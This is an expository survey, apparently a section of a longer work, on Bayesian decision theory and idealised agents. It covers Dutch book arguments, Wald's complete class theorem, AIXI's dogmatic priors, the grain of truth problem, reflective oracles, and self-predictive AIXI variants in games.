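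Some philosophers also deny that an agent can have credences about the acts it is currently choosing between. Elliott argues that it can in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*. *Notes to Decision Theory* (Steele and Stefánsson 2020) cites James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz for the stronger claim that deliberation often requires such credences.

"I follow policy π" and "this program controls the heater" are propositions too, so the framework covers actions, policies and designs. But it only represents preferences and does not specify how to choose. Jeffrey's rule was to perform the act with the highest U, which is EDT, and causal theorists have since stated their rules in the same framework. Bolker's theorem therefore does not settle the dispute between CDT and EDT.

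### Bets that lose for certain

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees a net loss. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used the idea to argue that credences should obey the axioms of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of an agent with a credence of 0.51 in both a statement and its negation. If the agent pays 51 cents for a $1 bet on each, it spends $1.02 and gets back exactly $1 whichever is true. An agent whose credences obey the axioms can't suffer a sure loss from any finite set of bets at prices it considers fair.

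This argument applies to an agent's beliefs at a single decision point. It assumes that credences set betting prices and that an agent who would accept each bet separately will accept them all together. By itself, it does not constrain how credences change over time.

David Lewis extended the argument to updating. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) describes its conclusion as a norm for how an agent ought to *plan* to respond to evidence. Suppose that the greenhouse owner gives a clear sky a probability of 0.45 and frost given a clear sky a probability of 0.5, but plans to raise the probability of frost to 0.6 on seeing a clear sky. A bookie who knows this can make a profit with three bets, following a pattern that Talbott (2001) works through:

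1. Before the sky is visible, the owner pays 4.5 cents for a bet that returns 10 cents if it is clear.
2. The owner also sells the bookie, for 50 cents, a bet that pays $1 if there is a frost. The bet is off if the sky is cloudy.
3. If the sky is clear, the owner buys the same $1 bet on frost back for 60 cents.

On a cloudy night, the owner loses the 4.5 cents. On a clear night, the owner loses 10 cents on the two frost bets together and gets 10 cents back from the first bet. The owner therefore loses 4.5 cents either way, despite having considered every price fair at the time.

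The loss depends on a plan that exists before the evidence arrives, so Lewis's argument is about policies for changing beliefs. An owner who had no plan, sees a clear sky and ends up with a probability of 0.6 may be coherent from then on, in which case no later set of bets has to produce a certain loss. A UDT agent can meet the argument's requirement without revising any probabilities, as Dai's agent did when it predicted the balls from the urn. The argument also doesn't cover a bookie who changes the payoffs on cloudy nights according to what the owner would do on clear ones.

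The theorem behind the argument also assumes that any two things the agent might learn are incompatible. Gallow argues that this assumption fails in some situations, that agents who condition can then face sure losses themselves, and that the argument is therefore invalid. Forgetting is another problem. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, recounts William Talbott's example that most people are nearly certain what they had for breakfast today but know they won't be in a year. A bookie could exploit that, yet forgetting a breakfast isn't irrational. David Christensen pointed out that a bookie could also make a sure profit from a couple with a joint bank account who disagree about the weather, though neither need be at fault. Miller thinks that sure losses all come from uncorrected errors, whether they involve one person's beliefs at a single time, one person's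 beliefs over time, or different people's beliefs, so we can't treat only the first kind as a test of ideal rationality. He adds that such an ideal isn't a norm for human beings.

### Wald's theorem about policies

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald arrived at Bayesian policies without assuming anything about beliefs. He scored each policy by its expected payoff in every possible state, without assigning probabilities to the states. A policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one, and a policy is *admissible* if nothing dominates it. Wald's *complete class theorem* implies that, if there are finitely many states and mild mathematical conditions hold, every admissible policy has the highest expected payoff for some prior over the states.

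Suppose there are two states and four policies, and let p be the prior probability of state 1:

| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | Expected payoff | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10p | p is at least 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − p) | p is at most 0.4 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | p is between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | Never |

C dominates D, so D isn't optimal under any prior. The other three policies are admissible, and each is optimal for its own range of priors. The theorem also requires that the agent can choose between policies at random. If C weren't available, neither A nor B would dominate D, but tossing a coin between A and B would yield an average of 5 in each state, which does dominate D.

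A graph shows why the theorem holds. If each policy is a point with its two payoffs as coordinates, the points and their random mixtures fill a convex region. An admissible policy lies on the region's upper right edge, where a straight line can touch the region without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the ratio of the two prior probabilities. C is at a corner, so lines with many different slopes can touch the region there. An even mixture of A and C, which pays (8, 3), lies on a straight edge and is best only when p is 0.6.

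The theorem supplies some prior for each admissible policy. It gives no reason to hold that prior. Someone who chooses A behaves like a person who is confident of state 1, but choosing A doesn't make the confidence reasonable. The greenhouse policies illustrate this as well:

| Policy | Frost | No frost |
|---|---|---|
| Heat only when clear | −$28 | −$6 |
| Always heat | −$20 | −$20 |
| Never heat | −$100 | $0 |
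| Heat only when cloudy | −$92 | −$14 |

The last policy loses to the first in both states, so the owner can reject it without knowing how common frost is. Never heating is admissible because it is best if the prior probability of frost is below 1/13. It remains admissible even in a valley that has frost almost every night. Bruinsma and colleagues similarly point out that some statistical estimators are admissible but unreasonable.

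Wald's theorem doesn't settle whether to condition on an observation before choosing. In counterfactual mugging, neither paying nor refusing dominates, because paying gains $10,000 on heads and loses $100 on tails. Paying is best if the prior probability of heads is above about 1%, and refusing is best if it is below that.

### AIXI and its universal prior

AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, is the fullest Bayesian account of an agent. It has a prior over every environment that a computer program could describe, it conditions on everything it experiences, and it maximises expected reward over its whole future. Its prior prediction of observations and rewards e₁…eₜ, given its actions a₁…aₜ, is

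ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ)

The sum runs over all these environments ν, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. An environment with a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 20 bits. At each step t, after history h, AIXI takes the action that achieves the maximum in

V(h) = maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · [γₜ · r(e) + V(hae)]

where r(e) is the reward and the weights γ determine how much each step counts. This is backward induction again, with ξ in place of a known probability distribution. As AIXI conditions on its history, environments that predicted the history well gain weight. AIXI's prior causes difficulties even if one ignores that the agent is uncomputable and stands outside every environment it considers.

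The length of a program depends on the *universal Turing machine* that runs it, much as it depends on the programming language. The choice of machine hardly matters for pure prediction. Changing it changes the length of every shortest program by at most a constant, so a predictor with this kind of prior makes at most a limited number of extra errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that there is no similar result for AIXI, though Hutter and others had hoped for one.

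"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (Leike and Hutter, 2015) takes any computable policy π, however poor, and defines an environment that behaves just like the universal Bayesian mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. Once the agent departs from π, the reward is zero forever. Mixing this environment with ξ in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is small, produces a *dogmatic prior*, which still gives positive probability to every computable environment.

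With ε at 0.01, the threatening environment starts with 99% of the weight. As long as AIXI follows π, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so AIXI never gets evidence against the threat. If the highest possible reward is 1, AIXI expects less than 0.01 from departing from π, so it follows π for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Suppose that AIXI gets a reward for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and that π gets every third bit right. AIXI keeps following π, even though it would do better by guessing at random.

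Leike and Hutter estimate that a machine with this dogmatic prior needs only about seven extra bits to run any program written for the original machine. A predictor would soon correct a bias this small, because it sees the next observation whatever it predicted. AIXI sees only what follows the actions it takes, so it learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly but may never learn the value of the alternatives.

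Bayesian agents don't always get stuck like this. In a class of environments where no mistake is permanent and the agent always cares enough about the distant future, the Bayesian policy eventually does as well as the best one. In other environments, designers can make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. But an agent that explores more than its prior justifies is no longer maximising expected utility under that prior. Leike and Hutter warn that one such method requires actions that the agent expects to be very harmful or dangerous. An agent can even meet the usual standard of long-run success by falling into a trap where every policy does equally badly.

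Supporters of AIXI could once cite a proof that it is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter then proved that every policy has this property. If a rival policy differs from a given policy, there is some history after which they first act differently. Some computable environment produces that history, then gives the maximum reward forever if the agent takes the given policy's action and no reward if it takes any other. The rival does worse in that environment, so it can't dominate the given policy.

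Pareto optimality over environments is the same condition as Wald's admissibility, and the small table shows how it becomes trivial. Suppose we add a third state in which D yields 10 and the other policies yield 0. C no longer dominates D, and if the first two states are equally likely, D is the best policy once the third has probability above 1/6. Refusing dominated policies constrains an agent only when something has already limited the possible states, but a prior over all computable environments is attractive because it imposes almost no such limit.

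### Learners who are certain they will succeed

Bayesians often answer worries about priors by arguing that evidence should correct a bad prior in the long run. This is true for a coin of unknown bias if the prior gives some probability to every range of biases. The agent's beliefs will then, with probability one, converge on the true bias.

*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) describes a harder problem. An agent sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole sequence is periodic. Any finite string could be the start of a periodic sequence or a non-periodic one. An agent is *open-minded* if no finite string would permanently settle the question for it. Someone who knows an open-minded agent's prior can show it a repeating pattern until its credence in periodicity reaches one half, break the pattern until its credence falls below one half,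 and repeat this forever.

Every prior fails on infinitely many sequences, and an open-minded prior fails on sequences that are "typical" in a topological sense. Yet every Bayesian agent gives probability zero to the set of sequences on which it will fail. Belot grants that non-Bayesian methods fail on this problem too. He objects that Bayesians aren't allowed to admit any chance of failure, although they can see how many sequences they would fail on. A Bayesian may doubt that topological size should guide belief, and every prior on a space like this gives probability zero to some topologically large set. That weakens the claim that failure is to be expected, but the agent is still certain of success on a problem where no method always succeeds.

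Savage and other subjective Bayesians have relied on a second group of results about the *merging of opinions*. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins considered two agents with priors P and Q, where every event with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P. They proved that, with probability one according to Q, the two agents' predictions about the entire future converge as they condition on the same observations. If Q describes how the world works, the agent with prior P learns to predict correctly.

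Suppose a coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time. One person starts out 90% confident that it favours heads and another only 10% confident. After 13 heads and 7 tails, their confidence rises to 99.8% and 87.7%. Such convergence is a good reply to the charge that Bayesian beliefs merely reflect arbitrary starting points, as long as people agree about what has probability zero. In Belot's problem, they don't. An agent who treats each digit as a fair coin toss gives periodicity a probability of zero, while another agent could spread all of its credence over periodic sequences. Both agents give positive probability to every finite string, but their probabilities for periodicity stay at zero and one however many digits they see.

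The theorem also concerns agents who watch the same events, and it establishes less about agents who act. The dogmatic prior's threatening environment assigns the same probabilities as ξ to everything that happens while the agent follows π. The two differ only in what would follow actions the agent doesn't take, and merging along the observed history doesn't remove that difference.

### Describing, advising and building agents

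Savage's, Bolker's and Wald's theorems support the claim that one can describe a rational agent as Bayesian. This description can be true of an agent that never calculates a probability. The greenhouse controller with a stored table behaves like an expected utility maximiser, and it would even if its owner had copied the table from a neighbour. Several priors may also describe the same agent equally well.

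Dutch book arguments come closest to supporting the further claim that agents should reason in a Bayesian way, since they recommend coherent credences and a plan to condition. But exact conditioning takes too much computation in all but the simplest problems. Bruinsma and colleagues call the standard justifications "practically meaningless" because the usual theorems don't cover approximations. Variational inference, a common approximation, replaces the exact answer with a simpler distribution and tends to understate uncertainty. They still have confidence in Bayesian methods because of successes such as breaking the Enigma cipher and finding the wreck of Air France Flight 447. They recommend using Bayesian inference to check what a set of assumptions implies, then changing the assumptions if the results look wrong, which doesn't commit anyone to conditioning a single prior forever.

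None of these theorems shows that a good design must contain a prior and update it. The best program for a machine, in Russell and Subramanian's sense, may contain neither probabilities nor utilities, and a dogmatic prior can make an exact Bayesian agent perform worse than one that guesses. An argument for building agents that update a prior has to depend on the task and the available alternatives.

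Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, make an argument of this kind about AI agents built from language models. They propose a separate control layer that has beliefs about the task, such as the probability that a piece of code will pass its tests, and that calls another model or tool only when the information is worth more than it costs. They don't think the language models need to be Bayesian. The controller discounts unreliable or overlapping sources. If a report favours success by 4 to 1 and the controller gives it half weight, a credence of 50% rises to 67% instead of 80%. Papamarkou and colleagues claim in their abstract that coherent decisions require Bayesian principles at this level, but in the body of the paper they call explicit beliefs "a feasible approach" and acknowledge that many reinforcement learning methods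 do without them. They also concede there is little evidence that systems coordinated by prompts alone suffer without a Bayesian layer, particularly on short or low-stakes tasks. They offer their examples as starting points for future systems and report no experiment comparing the two approaches.

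## Bayesian agents inside the world they predict

AIXI can get stuck on a bad policy even when nothing in its environment is trying to predict it. Other agents in the environment create a further problem for its prior. By a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, a Bayesian agent learns to predict what happens to it if its prior doesn't rule out the true environment. But an environment with a rival is at least as complex as the rival, which may be as complex as the agent. So for the theorem to apply, the agent's prior has to include environments that contain agents like itself.

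In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever, where each maximises expected utility and gives positive probability to the policies the others actually follow. They showed that play converges to an approximate *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain more than a tiny amount by changing policy while the others keep theirs. Their condition on the priors is known as a *grain of truth*. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best policies for agents whose priors range over that class.

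Small classes are easy to find. Take a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 per round and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Let the class contain every policy of the form "cooperate until round t or until the opponent defects, then defect forever", along with the policy that never defects first. A player who is sure that the opponent will switch in round 10 does best to switch in round 9, if future rounds matter enough, and that policy is in the class too. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that the class no longer contains all its best responses once tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added. Against an opponent who may forgive, it can be best to defect and then start cooperating again, and no policy in the class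 does that.

### Two agents who model each other

In *matching pennies*, two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins if the sides match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose each player runs a program that simulates the other and picks the winning side. Player 1's simulation of player 2 must include player 2's simulation of player 1, which includes another simulation of player 2, and so on, so neither program ever finishes.

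AIXI runs into the same difficulty, although it doesn't simulate its opponent in this way. Its class contains environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that only rise towards the true value. AIXI's mixture over these environments can be approximated in the same way, but its choices can't, because choosing requires comparing the values of two actions exactly. If both players are AIXI, player 1's environment consists of the game plus an AIXI agent. That environment isn't in player 1's class, so player 1 gives it a prior probability of zero, and the same holds for player 2. They may still predict each other tolerably well through computable approximations, but the convergence theorem no longer guarantees it.

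Adding the missing environment to the class doesn't help. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains, expanding player 1's prior to cover player 2's policy may change player 1's best policy. Player 2's prior then has to cover the new policy, which may change player 2's best policy to one that player 1's prior doesn't yet cover. The process ends only with a class that already contains the best policies for priors over that class.

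### An oracle that can toss a coin

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced a tool that later made it possible to construct such a class. An *oracle* is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it couldn't compute. Their *reflective oracle* takes a program T, an input x and a number p, and answers the question

Is the probability that T outputs 1 on input x greater than p?

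T can toss coins and query the same oracle, so a program can query the oracle about itself. That seems to allow a version of the liar paradox. A program could query whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no, which would make any definite answer false.

A reflective oracle avoids this because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. It must say yes whenever the probability is above p and no whenever it is below. Let z be the chance that it says yes to the liar program, which then outputs 1 with probability 1 − z:

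| Chance of "yes" | Chance that the program outputs 1 | Required answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Always no |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Always no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Any, including a random one |
| 0 | 1 | Always yes |

Only a fair coin toss is consistent.

Programs that may run forever give the oracle more freedom. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for any p below 0.3 and no for any p above 0.5, but its answers in between are unconstrained. Those answers in effect divide the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, so every program ends up with output probabilities that sum to 1.

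An agent can use the same device to choose between actions. If V(a) and V(b) are the values of actions a and b, on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(a) − V(b) + 1) / 2

and asks whether this is above one half. With values of 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle says yes and the agent takes a. If the values are equal, the answer may be random, but then either action is equally good. An ordinary program could calculate both values to more and more decimal places without ever finding out whether they were the same.

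Leike and colleagues proved that the class of environments computable with a reflective oracle contains its own Bayesian mixture, and that the best policy for that mixture is computable with the same oracle. A Bayesian agent with a prior over this class can therefore assign positive probability to its true environment (a "grain of truth") even when that environment contains other such agents. The class also includes every computable policy.

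They also showed that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answers, though it has no way to determine how close its current guess is. The program goes through a list of all possible questions. At stage k it picks rough answers to the first k questions, runs each program involved for k steps, and checks that the answers are consistent with the results so far. If they are, it refines them and adds another question. If they can't be extended, it backtracks. Since there are only finitely many rough answers at each stage, it eventually stops revising any given one. Reflective oracles cannot be used to determine which programs halt, because their random answers hide too much information.

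### When the players don't know the game

A grain of truth guarantees that agents learn to predict what will happen under the policies they follow, but not that they find good policies. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with two Bayesian agents who play matching pennies without knowing the rules or that there is an opponent. Player 1 repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always shows heads, so player 1 wins two rounds in three. Player 2 could win every round by showing the opposite of player 1's pattern, and player 1 could win every round by always showing heads. But neither ever changes its policy, because each has a dogmatic prior that leads it to expect zero reward forever if it does.

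Thompson sampling solves this problem. The agent draws an environment at random from its posterior and acts as if that environment were the true one, which makes it explore enough to learn. In any computable game where every player uses Thompson sampling, the probability that each player is within ε of the best response to the others approaches one, for any ε above zero. The players still don't learn what would happen in situations they never reach.

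Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) showed in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that ordinary Bayesian players are enough for known games. Leike and Taylor are coauthors, and the work corrects their 2016 paper. That paper suggested that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem follows immediately, but did not construct the class of policies the theorem needs. It also wrongly required every player to know that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues construct the class and a mixture of its policies that also belongs to the class. A player who uses this mixture to predict each opponent satisfies Kalai and Lehrer's condition.

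The result is surprising in matching pennies. Players who know the rules and care little about future rounds end up showing heads and tails at random with roughly equal probability, even though a Bayesian never needs to randomise, since some deterministic policy is always at least as good. The deterministic policies may not be in the class, however, because the players rely on the oracle to break ties.

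Earlier theorems had suggested that no such result was possible. John Nachbar proved that, in games like this one, a class of policies can't meet all of these conditions:

- the players learn to predict one another;
- the class stays the same under simple changes, such as renaming the actions;
- for every policy that randomises, the class also has a deterministic policy that sticks to actions the random one takes reasonably often;
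- every player always has a nearly best response in the class.

The reflective class fails the third condition. It contains policies that, at step t, do the opposite of what the t-th program on a list of all programs would do. Every deterministic policy is somewhere on the list, so at some step it takes an action that these policies never take at that step.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different obstacle. If small random amounts are added to the payoffs, two actions will almost never have exactly the same value, so rational players won't randomise. They will then either fail to predict each other or miss chances to exploit a predictable opponent. Wyeth and colleagues reply that payoffs involving arbitrary real numbers fall outside their framework, and that the oracle has enough freedom with unfinished programs to make the values exactly equal. This answers the objection mathematically,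 but it makes the equilibrium depend on exact ties that the oracle has to arrange.

All the players must also consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people in general, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. A limit-computable procedure may also take far longer than any real agent has.

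### Treating AIXI's actions as data

A simpler way to put AIXI inside its world would be to change what it predicts. Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as inputs that it doesn't predict. It could instead apply its simplicity-weighted prior to the whole sequence of actions and observations, as if one program had generated both. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent *joint AIXI* in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It reasons evidentially, because taking an action raises the weight of programs that predicted the action, which may change what the agent expects to happen next.

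Researchers had generally assumed, without proof, that this approach fails. Joint AIXI's actions may again be too complex for any program in its class to generate. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions, and ask whether the agent can still learn to predict its observations.

Their negative result concerns a very simple environment, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as a reward. There is an infinite sequence of actions for which joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the next reward will match its action. The probability it assigns to the whole sequence of rewards shrinks towards zero, whereas the probability ordinary AIXI assigns stays above a fixed positive number.

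The positive result depends on normalising the prior's probabilities. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one. For example, the prior might assign 0.6 to one digit and 0.1 to the other, leaving 0.3 unassigned. *Normalising* rescales the two probabilities to 0.86 and 0.14. Joint AIXI then learns to predict any deterministic environment in its class, whatever the actions are. Together, the two results imply that in the copying environment joint AIXI keeps assigning probability to the sequence ending, rather than continuing to expect the wrong digit.

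Neither result shows how joint AIXI would behave in practice. The troublesome actions form an uncomputable sequence that joint AIXI may never choose, and nobody knows whether the positive result extends to environments that involve chance. Wyeth and Hutter think a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle deals with these problems neatly, because its actions are no harder to compute than the environments it considers. They add that this version still has unlimited computing power, so its implications for an agent that improves itself are unclear.

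### Predicting one's own next move

AIXI chooses its current action by working out the best action at every later step. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues described Self-AIXI, an agent that skips this planning. It has two sets of beliefs, one about its environment and one about which policy it is following. It estimates how well each available action would turn out if it then behaved as it expects to, and takes the best one. That action is usually a slight improvement on the one it had predicted. The agent learns about itself from its past actions, including this one, so it comes to expect its own improvements.

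Catt and colleagues tested an approximation of Self-AIXI against a planning approximation of AIXI in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in two. They also proved that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's over time, under two assumptions. One is that the agent's actual policy belongs to the class of policies it considers, which raises the grain of truth problem again. They left the choice of class for later work, and Wyeth and colleagues have since shown that a reflective oracle provides a suitable one.

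The other assumption, which Catt and colleagues call *sensible off-policy*, limits how wrong the agent can be about the results of actions it doesn't take. They conjectured that it normally holds. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, argues that making this assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion, and gives an example called *sink or swim*. An agent on an island wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying put is worth 0.5, reaching the other island is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. AIXI plans to jump in and then swim, which is worth 1. A self-predicting agent that thinks it would swim with probability 0.4 values jumping at 0.4, so it stays where it is and never finds out that it would have swum.

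The outcome also depends on whether the agent treats jumping as evidence about itself. Suppose it gives 40% to having a bold policy, which jumps with probability 0.9 and always swims, and 60% to having a timid one, which jumps with probability 0.1 and always sinks. If it jumps, the probability that it is bold rises to

0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.36 / 0.42 = 0.86

Jumping is then worth 0.86, so the agent jumps. Wyeth and colleagues noticed that one of Catt and colleagues' formulas leaves out this update. They think the omission was probably unintended, because the formula is inconsistent with the rest of Catt and colleagues' paper. Taken literally, the formula would turn Self-AIXI from an evidential agent into a causal one that looks only one step ahead.

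*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) removes the disputed assumptions by having Self-AIXI explore. The modified agent usually takes the action that looks best but occasionally takes one at random, which is enough to make it nearly optimal in the long run. Exploration is riskier where mistakes are permanent. Catt and colleagues had aimed for a weaker standard than optimality in every environment, noting that agents that meet the stronger standard "also die with certainty".

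### A robot in a radioactive room

Self-prediction is most useful to an agent that can't rely on its own hardware. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into such a room, because each time it would plan to behave properly. Suppose that cleaning the room is worth 10, misbehaving there costs 20, and the robot misbehaves 80% of the time. AIXI values going in at 10, however often it has gone wrong before. An agent that has learned to predict its own conduct values it at

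0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 20 = −14

and stays out.

Wyeth's proposed agent, *self-reflective AIXI*, combines ideas from joint AIXI and Self-AIXI. It has a single set of beliefs about actions and observations together, and it uses a reflective oracle so that its hypotheses can include its own behaviour. It chooses only its next action, deliberately giving up planning, because an agent that plans all its future actions assumes it will be in control when the time comes. The agent does worse in sink or swim because of this caution, and Wyeth suspects that some such trade-off is unavoidable.

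He had hoped to show that an agent that trusts itself enough avoids this loss. His theorem stated that, in a deterministic environment, an agent that is almost certain it will follow its own policy is close to optimal. He has since added a note that the proof fails, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it never takes, and that the theorem probably isn't true as stated. He also observed that, with a shared reflective oracle, joint beliefs and Self-AIXI's separate beliefs about itself and its environment give every history the same probability up to a constant factor. This still holds, so an agent that starts with either kind of belief can learn what the other kind assumes.

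### Universes with similar agents in them

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applies the idea of joint beliefs to games. Its agents consider possible *universes*, each of which specifies how both the agent and everything around it will behave. If w(λ) is the current probability of universe λ, taking action a changes it to

w(λ | a) = w(λ) · λ(a) / ρ(a)

where λ(a) is the probability of the action in that universe and ρ(a) is its average over all universes. The agent's own action is thus evidence about which universe it is in, and so about the other agents there.

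Suppose that two agents play the earlier prisoner's dilemma, and that one of them considers two equally likely universes. In one, each agent independently cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the other, with probability 0.1. If the agent cooperates, the probability of the cooperative universe rises to 0.9, and the other agent cooperates with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If the agent defects, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.18 that the other agent cooperates. Cooperating is therefore worth 1.64 and defecting 1.36, so the agent cooperates. A causal agent would put the probability that the other agent cooperates at 0.5 whichever option it chose. It would value cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2, so it would defect.

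This cooperation may not last. After one round of mutual cooperation, the odds on the cooperative universe are 81 to 1. Defecting now would only lower them to 9 to 1, which still leaves the other agent 82% likely to cooperate. For the next round alone, defecting is worth 2.64 and cooperating about 1.80, so the agent would defect even though it has just become convinced that it habitually cooperates. Neither universe contains an agent that reasons this way, so the agent's beliefs lack a grain of truth.

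*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends reflective oracles to whole universes. It also introduces an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, which can predict universes whose inhabitants use the same inductor. The prior favours simple universes, so similarity between agents is likely from the start. Suppose describing one agent takes 100 bits and describing a second as a copy of it takes 5. A universe with two copies then takes 105 bits, while one with two unrelated agents of the same size takes 200. The prior therefore gives the universe with copies 2⁹⁵ times the weight of any particular universe with unrelated agents.

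The agent's *embedded best response* is the policy π with the highest expected reward when the probability of a history is

Π π(a | h) · ρ(e | h, a)

The product runs over the steps of the history. At each step, the agent's policy supplies the factor for the action a, and its beliefs about the universe supply the factor for the observation e that follows. If every agent does this and has a grain of truth, their play converges to an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each policy is a best response given that agent's beliefs, including those about how similar the others are. Under further conditions, they approach an *embedded equilibrium*, which uses the true similarities. Twins can cooperate in these equilibria, whereas defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single prisoner's dilemma.

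Subjective equilibria are weaker than their name suggests, because they can depend on beliefs that the agents never test. An agent may cooperate because it believes that its own defection would be evidence that the other agent will defect. If it never defects, it gets no evidence about whether this belief is true, just as the agent that never jumps into the water gets no evidence about what would happen if it did.

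### What these agents choose

| Agent | What its beliefs cover | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI with a reflective oracle | The environment | A policy for all later steps |
| Joint AIXI | Actions and observations together | A policy for all later steps |
| Self-AIXI | The environment and, separately, its own policy | The next action |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Actions and observations together | The next action |
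| Agent with an embedded best response | Whole universes, including itself | A policy for all later steps |

All of these agents belong on or near the action level of Wyeth's ladder, despite the last column. The embedded best response is a whole policy, but the agent can find it by working backwards, because the predictions ρ(e | h, a) depend only on the history and the latest action, not on what the policy would do in other situations. All five agents also condition on what they have observed, so in transparent Newcomb each would take both boxes on seeing the million. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* sets aside functional decision theory and the policy-evidential theory of Everitt, Leike and Hutter, partly because they are hard to formalise for long sequences of choices.

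None of these theories covers the choice of an agent design, since none limits the agent's time or memory. Wyeth's agent comes slightly closer, because the world can interfere with its actions. But unlike Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy, all of these agents have a fixed list of actions and take turns with their surroundings, so they are embedded only in the sense that they can have beliefs about themselves.

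### Whether deliberation leaves room for prediction

Self-prediction also conflicts with Isaac Levi's well-known claim that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that someone can't have probabilities for their options while deciding among them. Wolfgang Spohn had argued in the 1970s that a decision theory shouldn't contain such probabilities.

One argument for this view comes from betting. If a credence is a willingness to bet at certain odds, a bet on one's own action doesn't measure how likely one thought the action was. Suppose that on a cloudy evening, when the greenhouse owner would normally leave the heater off, someone offers a ticket that pays $100 if the owner runs it. Heating costs $20 and saves an expected $4.55, so the ticket is worth up to $84.55 to the owner, who can buy it and then turn the heater on. That price reflects the net cost of heating, and it would be the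 same however unlikely the owner had thought heating was.

Levi also argued that an agent that knows which option is best, and is certain it will choose rationally, must give every other option a probability of zero. He held that an option that certainly won't be taken isn't available, so the agent has nothing to choose between.

James Joyce and Alan Hájek reject the conclusion. The betting argument shows that offering a bet can change what someone will do. This is a problem for measuring credences by bets, but it doesn't show that the credence doesn't exist. A friend can think it 90% likely that the owner will leave the heater off, and so can the owner an hour before deciding. It would be strange if the owner had to lose that opinion on starting to deliberate. Joyce adds that beliefs about one's own free choices are unusual because they can help make themselves true, so an agent can revise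 them while deliberating and become certain only when it decides.

The formal theories don't need everything that Levi and Spohn deny. Self-AIXI evaluates its next action using probabilities for its *later* actions, which it isn't yet choosing. The embedded agent doesn't favour an action because it expects to take it. In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma above, it gave itself a 50% chance of cooperating, but its choice depended on how likely cooperation was in each universe, and the overall 50% favoured neither option. Spohn later proposed equilibria in which players' actions can be evidence about one another, and these helped inspire the embedded equilibria.

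Levi's argument from rationality is a more serious difficulty for them, because conditioning on an action with probability zero is undefined. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* deals with this by requiring a *grain of uncertainty*, meaning that the agent gives every possible history a nonzero probability. Wyeth's agent meets the same requirement, so its formula would never divide by zero, even if the agent read its own source code and worked out what it would do. Another response is to reconsider what counts as an option. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann has tried to derive an agent's options from its beliefs, so that the theory doesn't have to supply a list in advance.

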